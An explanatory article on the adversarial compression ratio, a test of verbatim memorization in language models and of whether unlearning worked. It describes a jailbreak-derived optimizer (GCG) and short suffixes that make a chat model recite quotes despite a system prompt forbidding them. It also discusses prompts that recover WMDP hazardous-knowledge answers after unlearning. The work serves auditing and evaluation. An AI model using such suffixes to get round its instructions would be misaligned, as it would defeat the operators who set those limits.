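# The Adversarial Compression Ratio: A Test of Memorization and Unlearning in Language Models

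## What is the adversarial compression ratio, and how is it computed?

The adversarial compression ratio (ACR) measures whether a large language model has memorized a particular piece of text. It compares the length of the text with the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output that text word for word. The text counts as memorized if the prompt is shorter. Schwarzschild, Feng and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced the measure in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), mainly as a tool for copyright disputes. They also used it to check unlearning, which means changing a trained model, or its instructions, so that it no longer holds or reveals chosen information.

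A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt always produces the same output.

Prompt length matters because a chat model asked to repeat a paragraph from its prompt will usually do so, whether or not the paragraph was in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using OLMo 2 32B Instruct, whose training set is public. They told the model to repeat the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and 3,000 from after its training cutoff. It reproduced 70.1% of the openings from its training data and 70.6% of the later ones. The existence of a prompt that produces a text is therefore not evidence of memorization,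 so a definition based on reproduction has to restrict the prompt somehow.

### Earlier definitions of memorization

Tests of memorization usually restrict the prompt to the beginning of a training text and check whether the model writes the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it under greedy decoding when prompted with the k tokens that precede it in the training data. In the paper's example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the test is whether the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789". In the paper's experiments, the model always had to reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. Later papers call this discoverable memorization.

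Schwarzschild and colleagues criticize this test on three grounds. First, text counts as not memorized even if the exact continuation is the model's second choice. Second, a model's owner can evade detection by changing the model just enough to prevent perfect recitation. Third, the tester has to choose how many tokens to supply and how many the model must reproduce, and calibrating those choices usually requires separate data.

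They describe the definition as "very permissive" from the model owner's point of view, meaning that it misses some text that the model has memorized. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450, with no change to its weights. The definition can also count text that a model hasn't memorized. GPT-2 models, trained on a different dataset, still completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

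One can address the first complaint and still use completion. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) proposes querying the model many times with random sampling and calculating the probability that the text appears at least once. Greedy tests find less extraction than this method does, even when the number of queries is modest. But the method doesn't address the case ACR's inventors care about most, in which a model's owner has deliberately suppressed the completion.

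Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, drop the requirement that the prompt come from the training text. They count a training example as extractably memorized if an adversary without access to the training set can construct any prompt that makes the model produce it. Schwarzschild and colleagues call this definition "very restrictive" for the model's owner, because the prompt might contain the whole text and an instruction to repeat it, in which case every training text could count as memorized.

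The objection applies more to the definition's wording than to how researchers have used it. Nasr and colleagues prompted open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and looked for 50-token matches in the training data, and a five-token prompt cannot contain a 50-token answer. Still, an adversary can know a famous quotation without seeing the training set, and Cooper and colleagues agree that "repeat after me" prompts satisfy the definition. They trace the loophole to the first extraction paper on language models, from 2021, which acknowledged it in a footnote and avoided it by using only short prompts. ACR turns that workaround into a measurement by allowing any prompt but counting every token in it against the result.

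A third approach compares models instead of prompts. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) defines the memorization of a text as the average accuracy on it of models trained with it, minus the average accuracy of models trained without it. This accounts for predictability, since a text that any competent model could guess scores close to zero. But estimating the difference requires training many models. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 on each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of the documents, and these were small models of about 112 million parameters. Schwarzschild and colleagues reject the definition as impractical for legal use, and it seems unlikely that anyone would retrain a commercial model hundreds of times for a lawsuit.

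Counterfactual memorization would also give low scores to the texts that ACR most readily identifies as memorized. If a quotation appears in thousands of documents, removing one of them barely changes the model, even if the model recites the quotation reliably.

Schwarzschild and colleagues think that asking whether a text was in the training data is too strict a test for model owners, because a model can learn from a text without copying it. They compare a comedian who studies the greats with one who steals their jokes. Answering the question also depends on the company being open about its data, and the statistical tests designed to work without that openness are unreliable on models that see most of their text only once.

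They also object to perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. Small changes to the weights can shift it. A model's owner can also raise perplexity by flattening all the next-token probabilities without changing which token is most probable, so the greedy output stays the same. ACR depends only on the greedy output, so this flattening does not affect it.

### The ratio and its threshold

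Write M for the model, y for the target (the exact text that the tester tries to make the model reproduce), M(x) for the greedy output from a prompt x, and |·| for length in tokens. Then:

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|, where x* is the shortest prompt x such that M(x) = y.

A text y from the training data counts as memorized if ACR(M, y) exceeds a threshold τ(y), which the tester chooses. The ratio's inventors set τ to 1 in their experiments. For a set of texts, they report either the average ratio, which does not depend on the threshold, or the share of texts with a ratio above 1.

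Schwarzschild and colleagues illustrate the definition with two targets. "To be or not to be, that is the question." is 12 tokens long, and they found a 4-token prompt for it, "urgesTOBE quote!", so the ratio is 3. The prompt contains some of the target's words, which the definition allows. The other target is an obscure 26-token biographical sentence, and the shortest prompt they found for it had 45 tokens, so the ratio is about 0.58.

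The reason for the rule is that if a prompt has fewer tokens than the phrase it produces, the phrase "must be stored somehow within the weights" (Schwarzschild, 2024, *Rethinking LLM memorization*). The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) relates this idea to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that makes a computer print a given string. Here the model is the computer and the prompt is the program.

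A short prompt that elicits a text shows that the model memorized it only if equally short prompts cannot elicit ordinary text that the model never saw, and counting tokens does not guarantee that. With a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, a prompt token can carry up to about 15 bits of information, while a token in a predictable English sentence carries far fewer. So a ratio of 1 does not mean that the prompt and the text contain equal information, and a 14-token string of gibberish could in principle hold enough to specify a 17-token sentence that the model had not memorized. Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that a notion of compression based on perplexity might be more natural, but they chose token counts because people without technical training can follow them. Only experiments can show whether unseen text resists compression, and the checks by Schwarzschild and colleagues and a later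 counterexample from Cooper and colleagues point to different answers.

The inventors also exclude one class of high ratios by hand. A chat model told to count from 1 to 1,000 will produce thousands of tokens from a short prompt, but nobody would call that copying. They treat such "algorithmic" prompts as a gray area outside their scope because they are concerned with creative works.

The threshold τ need not be 1 or the same for every text. It can instead be the compression ratio that an ordinary compression program, which has not memorized the text, achieves on it. The model must then exceed that ratio. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried this with SMAZ, a compressor designed for short strings of natural language. If SMAZ shrinks a sentence to half its size, τ for that sentence is 2, so a ratio of 1.21 no longer counts as memorization.

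Far fewer of the paper's texts count as memorized under the SMAZ threshold, which is unsurprising because the average ratio for famous quotations was only 1.17 on one of its main test models. The paper calls the threshold a reasonable setting for regulators and litigators to adjust, and doesn't argue for any particular value. The choice matters a great deal because the same model, given the same prompt, can count as having memorized a text at τ = 1 but not under SMAZ. The SMAZ threshold is also an inexact standard, because SMAZ compresses bytes while ACR counts tokens.

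### Searching for the shortest prompt

Nobody can find x* by trying every prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than 10^58 possible prompts of 13 tokens. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore estimate it with a search procedure called MiniPrompt, which works on one prompt length at a time:

1. Fill a prompt with five random tokens. Run an optimizer on it for up to 200 steps, stopping as soon as the model's output matches the target exactly.
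2. After a success, save the prompt and start afresh with random tokens, one token shorter.
3. After a failure, start afresh with five tokens more. Each time the prompt grows, raise the limit on optimizer steps by 20%.
4. Stop when the next length to try is no longer than one that has failed, or no shorter than one that has succeeded. Report the last prompt that worked.

The optimizer is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which other researchers published in 2023 as a way of jailbreaking chatbots. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to list, for every position in the prompt, replacement tokens that look likely to make the target more probable. It then builds a batch of candidate prompts, each with one token replaced by a random choice from those lists, and keeps the candidate that makes the target most probable. The resulting prompts mostly look like gibberish. GCG needs the complete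 target from the start, so ACR can test a text that the tester already has but cannot discover unknown texts that a model has memorized.

In an invented example, the target text has 17 tokens. MiniPrompt first searches for a 5-token prompt for 200 steps and fails, then for a 10-token prompt for 240 steps and fails again. At 15 tokens, with a limit of 288 steps, it succeeds. With the same limit, it succeeds at 14 tokens and fails at 13. The next length would be 18, which is longer than a prompt that already works, so the search ends after at most 1,304 optimizer steps. The shortest prompt found has 14 tokens, so ACR = 17/14 = 1.21. This is above the threshold τ = 1, so the text counts as memorized.

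### Why the search underestimates the ratio

In that example, the search at 13 tokens failed after 288 steps from one random starting point, but a working 13-token prompt may still exist. A working 12-token prompt may exist too, but MiniPrompt would never look for it, because it stops trying shorter prompts the first time it fails at a length below one that worked. The prompt it reports is therefore at least as long as the true x*, and the ratio it reports is at most the true ACR.

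Positive results are therefore much stronger evidence than negative ones. A ratio above 1 comes with a prompt that anyone who has the model can run again, whereas a ratio below 1 means only that a particular search and budget found no prompt shorter than the text. Such a result is not evidence that the text is absent from the weights, and the same caution applies when the ratio falls after an attempt at unlearning. The ratio also depends on the optimizer. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced GCG with a random search that uses no gradients, it was slightly worse at finding short prompts, though the broad pattern across types of text stayed the same. A better optimizer would presumably raise some ratios.

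Cooper and colleagues found that prompts recorded as successes often fail to produce the target when the model generates text. The released code feeds in the prompt and target together and checks whether each target token is the model's top choice at its position. This is mathematically equivalent to greedy decoding, but the two computations round numbers slightly differently. Because the search stops at the first match, the top choice often leads by a tiny margin, so a rounding difference can change which token the model picks. That change can then alter every token after it.

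In 16 runs on two versions of Llama 2 13B, 11 of the prompts that the code marked as successful did not reproduce the target. The code generated and logged an output each time but never compared it with the target. Cooper and colleagues do not claim that the published figures contain this error, since they have not seen the underlying outputs. Adding the comparison is trivial. Without it, a reported ratio can be too high as well as too low.

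They worked around this by loosening the criterion, so that a prompt succeeds if the geometric mean of the target tokens' probabilities is at least 0.9. Under this rule they found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token target, the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". That gives a ratio of 1.21, the same as in the invented search, but it is not quite the same measurement because the looser rule doesn't guarantee that the model will output the target. At exactly 0.9 per token, the chance of sampling all 17 tokens in a row is 0.9^17, or about 17%, and greedy decoding might still choose a different token at some point.

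### Cost and access

Computing the ratio took Schwarzschild and colleagues a few minutes for a highly compressible text and around ten hours in the worst case, using one NVIDIA RTX A4000 workstation graphics card and models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Larger models took about as long on four such cards. At the worst-case rate, a hundred quotations would take one card about six weeks, and they say they lacked the resources to run the test on entire training sets.

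Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped introduce the adversarial compression ratio, describe computational inefficiency as the key limitation of this kind of test. *Evaluating LLM Memorization Using Soft Token Sparsity* proposes a stand-in that takes less compute, the adversarial sparsity ratio. Computing it means searching for sparse soft prompts that elicit the target. Soft prompts consist of freely adjustable input vectors instead of real tokens.

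Access to the model is the other practical obstacle, and it remains even when the search takes less computation. GCG needs gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights. Even the random search requires the probability that the model assigns to the target after each candidate prompt. An outsider can run the test on an open-weight model such as Llama 2, but testing a private model requires the owner's cooperation or a court order.

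## Does a high ratio show that a text was memorized?

A ratio above 1 shows that the model supplied part of the text. It may have done so from memory, or because the rest of the text was easy to predict once the prompt had given enough hints. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how often texts the model never saw also get ratios above 1. The evidence so far suggests this is uncommon but does happen, and nobody has measured the rate on a large set of comparable texts.

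### The 2024 validation experiments

Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that they cannot calculate an accuracy rate, because no labels exist to say which texts a model has really memorized. They ran what they call sanity checks instead. For these they used Pythia, a family of open models with a public training set called the Pile, and four kinds of text:

- 100 strings of 3 to 17 tokens, which they drew at random from the vocabulary
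- sentences from Associated Press articles of November 2023, well after the models' training
- random sentences from Wikipedia articles in the Pile
- 100 famous quotations, of the kind that appear many times in training data

In an appendix they added a fifth kind, ChatGPT's paraphrases of the 100 quotations. The results for the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters were:

| Text | Average ACR | Share with ACR above 1 |
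|---|---|---|
| Famous quotations | 1.17 | 47% |
| Paraphrased quotations | 0.68 | 11% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.58 | 8% |
| Associated Press sentences | 0.40 | 0% |
| Random strings | 0.21 | 0% |

This is roughly the order that a measure of memorization should produce. The gradient-free random search gave the same order for the four original categories, so GCG's use of gradients doesn't explain the pattern. But the text's predictability still might explain it, because both searches raise the probability of the target, which is presumably easier if the model already assigns it a high probability.

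The ratio also rises with model size. The share of quotations with a ratio above 1 was 15% for the model with 410 million parameters, 47% at 1.4 billion, 55% at 6.9 billion and 56% at 12 billion. Schwarzschild and colleagues see this as consistent with earlier findings that larger models memorize more. However, larger models are also better at predicting text outside their training data. The paper's charts by type of text cover only the two smaller models, so they don't show whether news sentences would still score zero at 12 billion parameters.

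A completion test on the same quotations shows the opposite trend. Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, found that Pythia models could complete 76% of the quotations at 410 million parameters but only 46% at 12 billion. Their definition doesn't specify how much of a quotation the tester supplies, so completing the last few words might be enough, and neither these figures nor the ratio can be treated as ground truth. Still, the estimates of how many quotations the smallest of these models has memorized are very different, at 76% by completion and 15% by the ratio.

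### The paraphrases that compressed

Of the 100 ChatGPT paraphrases, 11 had ratios above 1, although Pythia cannot have trained on them, because the Pile dates from 2020 and ChatGPT from 2022. Schwarzschild and colleagues nonetheless write that "we never observe compression of non-training data". They cite the drop from 47% to 11% as evidence that the ratio measures memorization of exact wording rather than ideas, but they don't discuss those 11 paraphrases.

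Some of the 11 paraphrases may change only a word or two of the original. Famous quotations also circulate in several versions, and ChatGPT may have reproduced one of those. In either case, the paraphrase would be a near-duplicate of training text and could fairly be called memorized. Any paraphrase without a near-duplicate in the training data is a false positive. The Pile is public, so someone could search it for each of the 11, but the paper doesn't report such a search.

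The paraphrases are the best control in the paper because they resemble the quotations in subject and style, and probably in length. News sentences don't, and they tend to contain names, dates and figures that a prompt would have to supply. The paper's claim holds if all 11 paraphrases are near-duplicates. But if they are all false positives, unseen text of this kind passes the test about a quarter as often as famous quotations do.

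### Why random strings say little about false positives

The result for random strings was almost guaranteed in advance, whatever the model. Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary. There are V^n possible strings of n tokens, but the number of shorter prompts is only

V + V² + … + V^(n−1) < V^n / (V − 1).

Under greedy decoding, each prompt has one output, so it can produce at most one string of n tokens. If the vocabulary has V tokens, at most about one string in V − 1 can therefore have a prompt shorter than itself. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the chance that any of 100 random strings is compressible is at most 100/31,999, or about 0.3%. Pythia's vocabulary is larger, so the bound is lower. These bounds also hold for untrained models.

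This argument doesn't rule out high ratios for unseen ordinary sentences, because ordinary sentences are a tiny fraction of all possible strings. Suppose, for illustration, that specifying a plain English sentence to a model that has never seen it takes an average of 5 bits per token. A 17-token sentence then takes 85 bits. At about 15 bits per token, a six-token prompt can carry 90 bits, so a perfectly efficient prompt would give a ratio of 17/6, or about 2.8, without any memorization. Real prompts are far less efficient, and a model's responses to gibberish may not include every ordinary sentence. Whether unseen sentences have ratios below 1 therefore depends on the model and the optimizer.

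Schwarzschild and colleagues recognize this danger. They say that a compression method used to detect memorization must not be "generally useful", or it will pick out any text the model can easily predict. Their main evidence that adversarial prompts meet this condition is the Associated Press result, and it is substantial evidence. The average ratio was 0.40, so the prompts were typically more than twice as long as the sentences.

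However, MiniPrompt tends to miss short prompts, which makes the method look better here. A better optimizer could turn some of those zeros into false positives.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers gives better support. Feng and colleagues calculated the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text, for the same four kinds of text on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. This measure didn't separate news sentences from famous quotations. If the compression ratio only tracked predictability, the two sets should have compressed about equally well, but 47% of the quotations passed and none of the news sentences did. This is a good reason to think that the ratio detects more than ordinary predictability. The experiment doesn't show how well a model can reconstruct an unseen sentence when an optimized prompt contains most of the sentence's words.

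### A quotation from after the training cutoff

Cooper and colleagues found a ratio above 1 for a text the model could not have seen in training. They tested Llama 2 13B, released in 2023, on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals. Brunson said that you're allowed to think about the worst possible scenario, but then have to do something about it. The remark is 23 tokens long, and they found a 22-token prompt that produces it, so the ratio is 1.05. The ratio for the Gretzky line, which the model had very likely seen many times, is 1.21.

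The Brunson prompt is mostly gibberish, but it contains "allowed", "worst", "think", "THEN", "go do about" and "possible scenario". GCG can put the target's own words in the prompt, which Cooper and colleagues often saw and call prompt leakage. A competent model can then restore the order and fill in the small words without having seen the sentence. The Gretzky prompt contains none of the target's words, so leakage can't explain that result.

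Cooper and colleagues suggest penalizing the overlap by changing the denominator to |x*| + λo, where o is the number of target tokens that the prompt reuses and λ is the penalty for each. If one counts about ten reused words in the Brunson prompt, even λ = 0.2 lowers its ratio to 23/24, which fails. Gretzky's ratio stays at 1.21. The Hamlet line from the 2024 paper would pass even at λ = 1, where counting two reused tokens lowers its ratio from 3 to 2. But they offer the formula as an observation and haven't validated it, and using it would require deciding whether "THEN" counts as a reuse of "then".

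The Brunson result is limited evidence against the test. It is one quotation, only just over the threshold, and Cooper and colleagues don't report how often unseen quotations pass. The result also relies on their looser rule for success, a mean probability of 0.9 per token. Over 23 tokens, that guarantees only a 9% chance of sampling the whole remark. The original definition requires greedy decoding to reproduce the text, and they don't say whether it does so from the Brunson prompt.

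Even so, 9% is a very high probability for a particular 23-token sentence that the model has never seen. The result makes it hard to treat a ratio above 1 as proof of memorization, especially if the ratio is close to 1 and the prompt shares many words with the target. It is much weaker evidence against treating a ratio of 3 as proof, and it doesn't suggest that Llama 2 failed to memorize Gretzky's line.

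Cooper and colleagues also object to the controls in the 2024 paper. Random strings and news sentences are not much like famous quotations, and the paper uses these controls only on Pythia. Its unlearning experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and Phi-1.5, with no controls on unseen text. The training data for those models isn't public, but their training cutoffs are known well enough to choose later text as a control.

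### Matched comparisons

As a remedy, Cooper and colleagues propose running the same test on similar texts that the model cannot have seen. These controls should match the suspect text in source, format and length, and the tester should use the same model and search budget for both. The tester then sets the threshold from the controls' scores.

Suppose that a tester has N controls, and that the text under suspicion is called the candidate. The tester calculates

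p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1).

With 99 controls and a tolerated false-positive rate of 5%, the candidate must have a higher ratio than the fifth-highest control to pass. If that control has a ratio of 1.10, a candidate at 1.21 counts as memorized and one at 1.05 doesn't. An unseen text chosen in the same way as the controls is guaranteed to pass at most 5% of the time. A candidate that fails may still be memorized.

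A single control establishes little, as the two quotations show. Gretzky's line has a higher ratio than Brunson's, but with N = 1 the formula can't give a p below 1/2. The compute needed to run MiniPrompt a hundred times may be why nobody has published a comparison of this size for ACR.

Cooper and colleagues did carry out a large matched comparison for completion. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated after its cutoff, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly:

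| Length of ending | Reproduced, training passages | False-positive floor, from later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10-token endings, the model reproduces controls about a quarter as often as training passages, so testing only training passages would greatly overstate memorization. For 50-token endings, the rate for controls is almost zero. The model reproduced only one, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

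Length matters even more when the score is a probability instead of a yes or no. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token ending needed a probability above 95% to count as memorized, while a 50-token ending needed only about 1 in 110,000.

These figures don't apply directly to ACR, because an optimized prompt is very different from the opening of a passage. But they do suggest caution about short targets such as the Hamlet and Gretzky lines.

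*Obliviate* (2025), a paper about an unlearning method, uses ACR to compare the opening sentences of the first Harry Potter book with matched rephrasings that the models had never seen. The rephrased sentences had ratios close to those of the originals after unlearning, which were below 1. This is mildly reassuring, but there were only five originals, and five controls can't establish a false-positive rate below one in six. The only rephrased sentence shown in the paper is also an easy control. In it, the Dursleys "delighted in declaring themselves entirely ordinary, if you please", which is stranger English than the original and probably harder to compress for that reason alone.

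Good controls for famous quotations are hard to find because a model's training data will include almost every quotation that was famous before its cutoff. Cooper and colleagues describe the same problem for Sherlock Holmes, since there are no new Arthur Conan Doyle stories to compare with the old ones. A tester can use other detective fiction or general prose instead, but this weakens the claim of memorization, and the tester should say so.

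### Predictable and common texts

Matched comparisons would also make it unnecessary to exclude counting sequences manually. A model that can list the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can presumably also list those from 48,211 to 49,210, which are unlikely to appear as a list in its training data. Both lists would have very high ratios, so neither would count as memorized. In an informal test of a similar case, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B was highly likely to keep repeating a phrase once the prompt had repeated it, even when the phrase was the nonsense "green pizza telescope".

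Feng and colleagues concede that some adversarial cases need a more carefully chosen threshold than 1, and suggest using the compression ratio that the program gzip achieves on the text. That works for simple repetition, which gzip compresses very well, but it works badly for counting, because gzip looks for repeated strings and can't predict the next number. Dang and Mohaisen argue more generally that neither a threshold of 1 nor a conventional compressor can separate memorization from strong generalization, because neither accounts for what the particular model can infer. They want a threshold based on the model's own baseline performance, which a matched comparison would provide.

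A string may also have a high ratio because its phrasing is common. One of the Wikipedia sentences that Schwarzschild and colleagues classify as memorized is "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana." They attribute its high ratio to such strings appearing many times on the internet. But the sentence reads like a template, with slots for a name, a type of building and a place. A model that had learned the template could produce the sentence from a short prompt, even if it had never read about the Burton. Repeating the search with an invented building in the same sentence would help show which explanation is right.

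Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) say in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* that it is unclear whether ACR can tell memorization from generalization in practice. Their test compares how likely an ending is after its real opening with how likely it is after random openings from the training data. "John Doe" might be a likely ending for "The murder was committed by", but the name is common in many other contexts, so its probability alone isn't evidence that the model memorized that sentence.

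On the largest LLaMA and OPT models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would label as memorized failed this test. Those methods use the probability of a text's ending given its opening. These results make their doubt about ACR reasonable, but Tiwari and colleagues have no direct evidence for it because they didn't run the test on texts with high compression ratios.

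### The adversarial sparsity ratio

The most direct way to distinguish memorization from predictability is to test a text on a model before and after the model trains on it. Feng and colleagues did this in 2025 for the adversarial sparsity ratio, their substitute for ACR that requires less compute.

A language model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. The sparsity ratio replaces the prompt with a single soft token, a weighted sum of the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. Feng and colleagues observe that one freely adjustable soft token can make a model produce almost any text of reasonable length, which is also a concern for unlearning audits that use soft prompts. They therefore limit how many of the weights can differ from zero. The ratio is

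√|y| / (smallest number of non-zero weights that elicits y).

Gradients can adjust the weights smoothly, which makes the search much faster than swapping tokens. If a 25-token target needs 200 non-zero weights, for example, the ratio is √25/200, or 0.025. The square root has no theoretical basis. It was chosen because it separated memorized from unmemorized text well in the study's data, so the reported separation is partly a product of that choice.

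Across the four kinds of text from the 2024 validation, the sparsity ratio had a correlation of 0.716 with ACR. That makes it a useful proxy for comparing groups of texts, but it leaves about half of the variation in ACR unexplained, so it's a poor substitute for judging a single text.

For the before-and-after test, the researchers took 200 invented authors from an existing set of questions and answers and had a GPT model turn the answers about each author into a Wikipedia-style article. They held back 20 of the articles and repeated the others between 1 and 70 times. They mixed the repeated articles with a million samples from the Pile and continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the mixture. Then they searched for sparse prompts that would make the model produce the original answers.

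For authors whose articles appeared 20 times, the trained model needed far fewer non-zero weights than the untrained one. For authors held back from training, the number of weights didn't fall significantly (p = 0.748), but the negative log-likelihood of the answers did (p = 0.00007), apparently because the model had learned general patterns in how the data described authors. So on this test the sparsity ratio distinguished learning about particular authors from learning these general patterns, while a simple measure of probability didn't.

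This is encouraging for compression-based measures in general, but it is indirect evidence for ACR. The 2024 paper has no such test, and the answers in this test convey facts from the training articles in different wording, so the experiment measures knowledge more than word-for-word memorization. The sparsity ratio also has no calibrated threshold above which a text counts as memorized. Feng and colleagues call this its main shortcoming and contrast it with ACR's clear cutoff at 1, but Brunson's remark suggests that ACR's cutoff needs calibrating too.

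## Can the ratio show whether unlearning worked?

A model's owner can stop it from reciting a text without removing the text from its weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues call the result an "illusion of compliance". A completion test can miss the memorized text if the model refuses or changes a single word. The compression ratio should be less likely to miss it, because MiniPrompt searches for any short prompt that still produces the text. In their 2024 paper, they tested the ratio on three attempts at unlearning, including a first one in which the model could not have forgotten anything.

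### A system prompt that forbids quotations

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a chat service places before the user's message. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat a system prompt telling it not to give famous quotes. The prompt does not change the model's weights, so the model retains whatever it had memorized.

The researchers first asked for a famous quote without the system prompt and let MiniPrompt add tokens to the request. Adding "Iron imper" was enough to get the line that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". With the system prompt in place, the same prompt produced an apology, but a new search found a different short suffix that produced the quote again. An auditor who only retried the old prompt would have concluded that the unlearning worked.

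The paper's appendix reports an average ratio for five quotations of 6.54 with the system prompt and 4.74 without it. It also says that the system prompt seems to make compression slightly harder. These statements conflict, since harder compression means longer prompts and a lower ratio. The two figures may be in the wrong order. All five quotations kept ratios above 1, so the conclusion that the model still had them memorized holds either way.

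Whichever order is right, the lower average is 28% below the higher one, even though no weights changed. With so few quotations, the ratio can shift that much without any forgetting.

The values are also not comparable with those for Pythia, because the paper appears to count only the added tokens and not the fixed request for a quote. For example, if 4 added tokens elicit a 24-token quotation, the ratio is 6. Counting a 6-token request as well would lower it to 2.4.

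### Fictitious authors

The second case uses TOFU, a benchmark that the same five researchers had built for testing unlearning. It contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, on all 4,000 pairs and then tried to make it forget 200 of them (5%). They used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the chosen answers less probable.

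After 16 steps, a little more than one pass through the forget set, the model could not answer any of the 200 questions in the exact words of its training data, but it still worked reasonably well otherwise. MiniPrompt could still compress what the paper calls "a considerable amount" of the forget set. After 20 steps, the model answered a question about one author's parents fluently but incorrectly, giving their jobs as environmental scientist and architect instead of real estate agent and doctor.

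This is decent evidence that the completion test fails before the model has lost everything it learned. But TOFU answers follow patterns. The correct answer in that example is "Hina Ameen's father is a Real Estate Agent, and her mother is a Doctor", and a model trained on thousands of similar sentences mostly needs the name and the two occupations, which a short prompt might supply. Running MiniPrompt on the same 200 answers with a copy of Phi-1.5 trained only on the other 3,800 pairs would test this. The paper doesn't report that check, though it would have taken little compute for a model of this size.

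### Harry Potter

In 2023, the Microsoft researchers Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich released a version of Llama-2-7B-chat that they had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The model no longer gave the usual answers to questions about the books, but Schwarzschild and colleagues found several signs that it still contained the knowledge.

They asked the model in Russian who Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape were, and it identified all three correctly. They also compared the probabilities it gave to true and false answers. Unlearning had made the true answers less likely, but they were still more likely than the false ones. The difference was statistically significant both before unlearning (p = 9.7 × 10⁻²⁴) and after (p = 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁴).

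Neither check shows that the model can still reproduce the books' text. Llama 2 may have learned who Dumbledore is from Russian web pages, and it can assign a true answer a higher probability than a false one without having stored the answer's wording. The compression test measures memorization more directly. Short optimized prompts elicited 57% of the Harry Potter texts from the original model and 50% from the unlearned one. The paper gives no error bars. If there were 100 texts in each group, the 7-point difference would be about one standard error, so it's unclear whether unlearning reduced the share.

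### Before-and-after comparisons without controls

The lack of controls on unseen text limits the conclusion about Harry Potter, but it hardly matters for the system prompt, because the model's weights are identical with and without the prompt.

Comparing the same texts before and after unlearning removes one source of error, since a sentence that is easy to guess was easy to guess both times. The result therefore supports the claim that unlearning barely changed how easily short prompts elicit these texts, but it doesn't show that the model had memorized half of them. If 10% of similar unseen texts would also pass, the excess over that floor fell from 47 points to 40, and most of the memorization survived. If the floor were 45%, the excess fell from 12 points to 5, and unlearning removed more than half of the memorization. The published figures are consistent with both cases, so the tester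 needs to measure the floor. Fine-tuning can move it, so it needs to be measured on both the original model and the unlearned one.

### Tests that put information in

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), three of whom had earlier worked on the ratio, argue that many tests supply the information they are meant to recover from the model. A recovered answer may therefore not have been in the model before the test.

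Their main example involves WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. An earlier study had optimized a 100-token prompt that, when placed before the biology questions, raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a prompt can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

There are fewer than 1,300 questions with four options each, so specifying the right answer to 55% of them takes about

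1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

The prompt therefore has room for all the answers it seemed to recover, but that doesn't mean it contained them. The optimizer used fewer than ten questions, and it's hard to see how it could have encoded the answers to more than a thousand others in the prompt.

To support the estimate, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, optimized a prompt on that model with seven questions, and then gave the prompt to the original model. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the prompt may instead have made the model better at picking letters in a multiple-choice test. Elsewhere in the paper, the same kind of attack reached 53.9% when they scored the letter the model preferred, but only 26.3% when they scored what it wrote. On either explanation,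 the rise in accuracy is poor evidence that the knowledge had survived unlearning.

Retraining can mislead in a similar way. Training Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some TOFU authors made it significantly better at held-out questions, although the authors are invented and their biographies should be unrelated. TOFU evidently contains patterns that carry over from one author to another, which makes the missing control in the 2024 experiment a more serious problem.

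The paper proposes that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible ("minimal information injection") and cover the ways people will really use the model, including free writing as well as multiple choice ("downstream task awareness"). The compression ratio does fairly well on both, because it counts every token of the prompt and requires the model to write the text out. Feng and colleagues recommend memorization tests of this kind as a high bar: if a text still counts as memorized after unlearning, the unlearning failed, but if it no longer does, the result is inconclusive.

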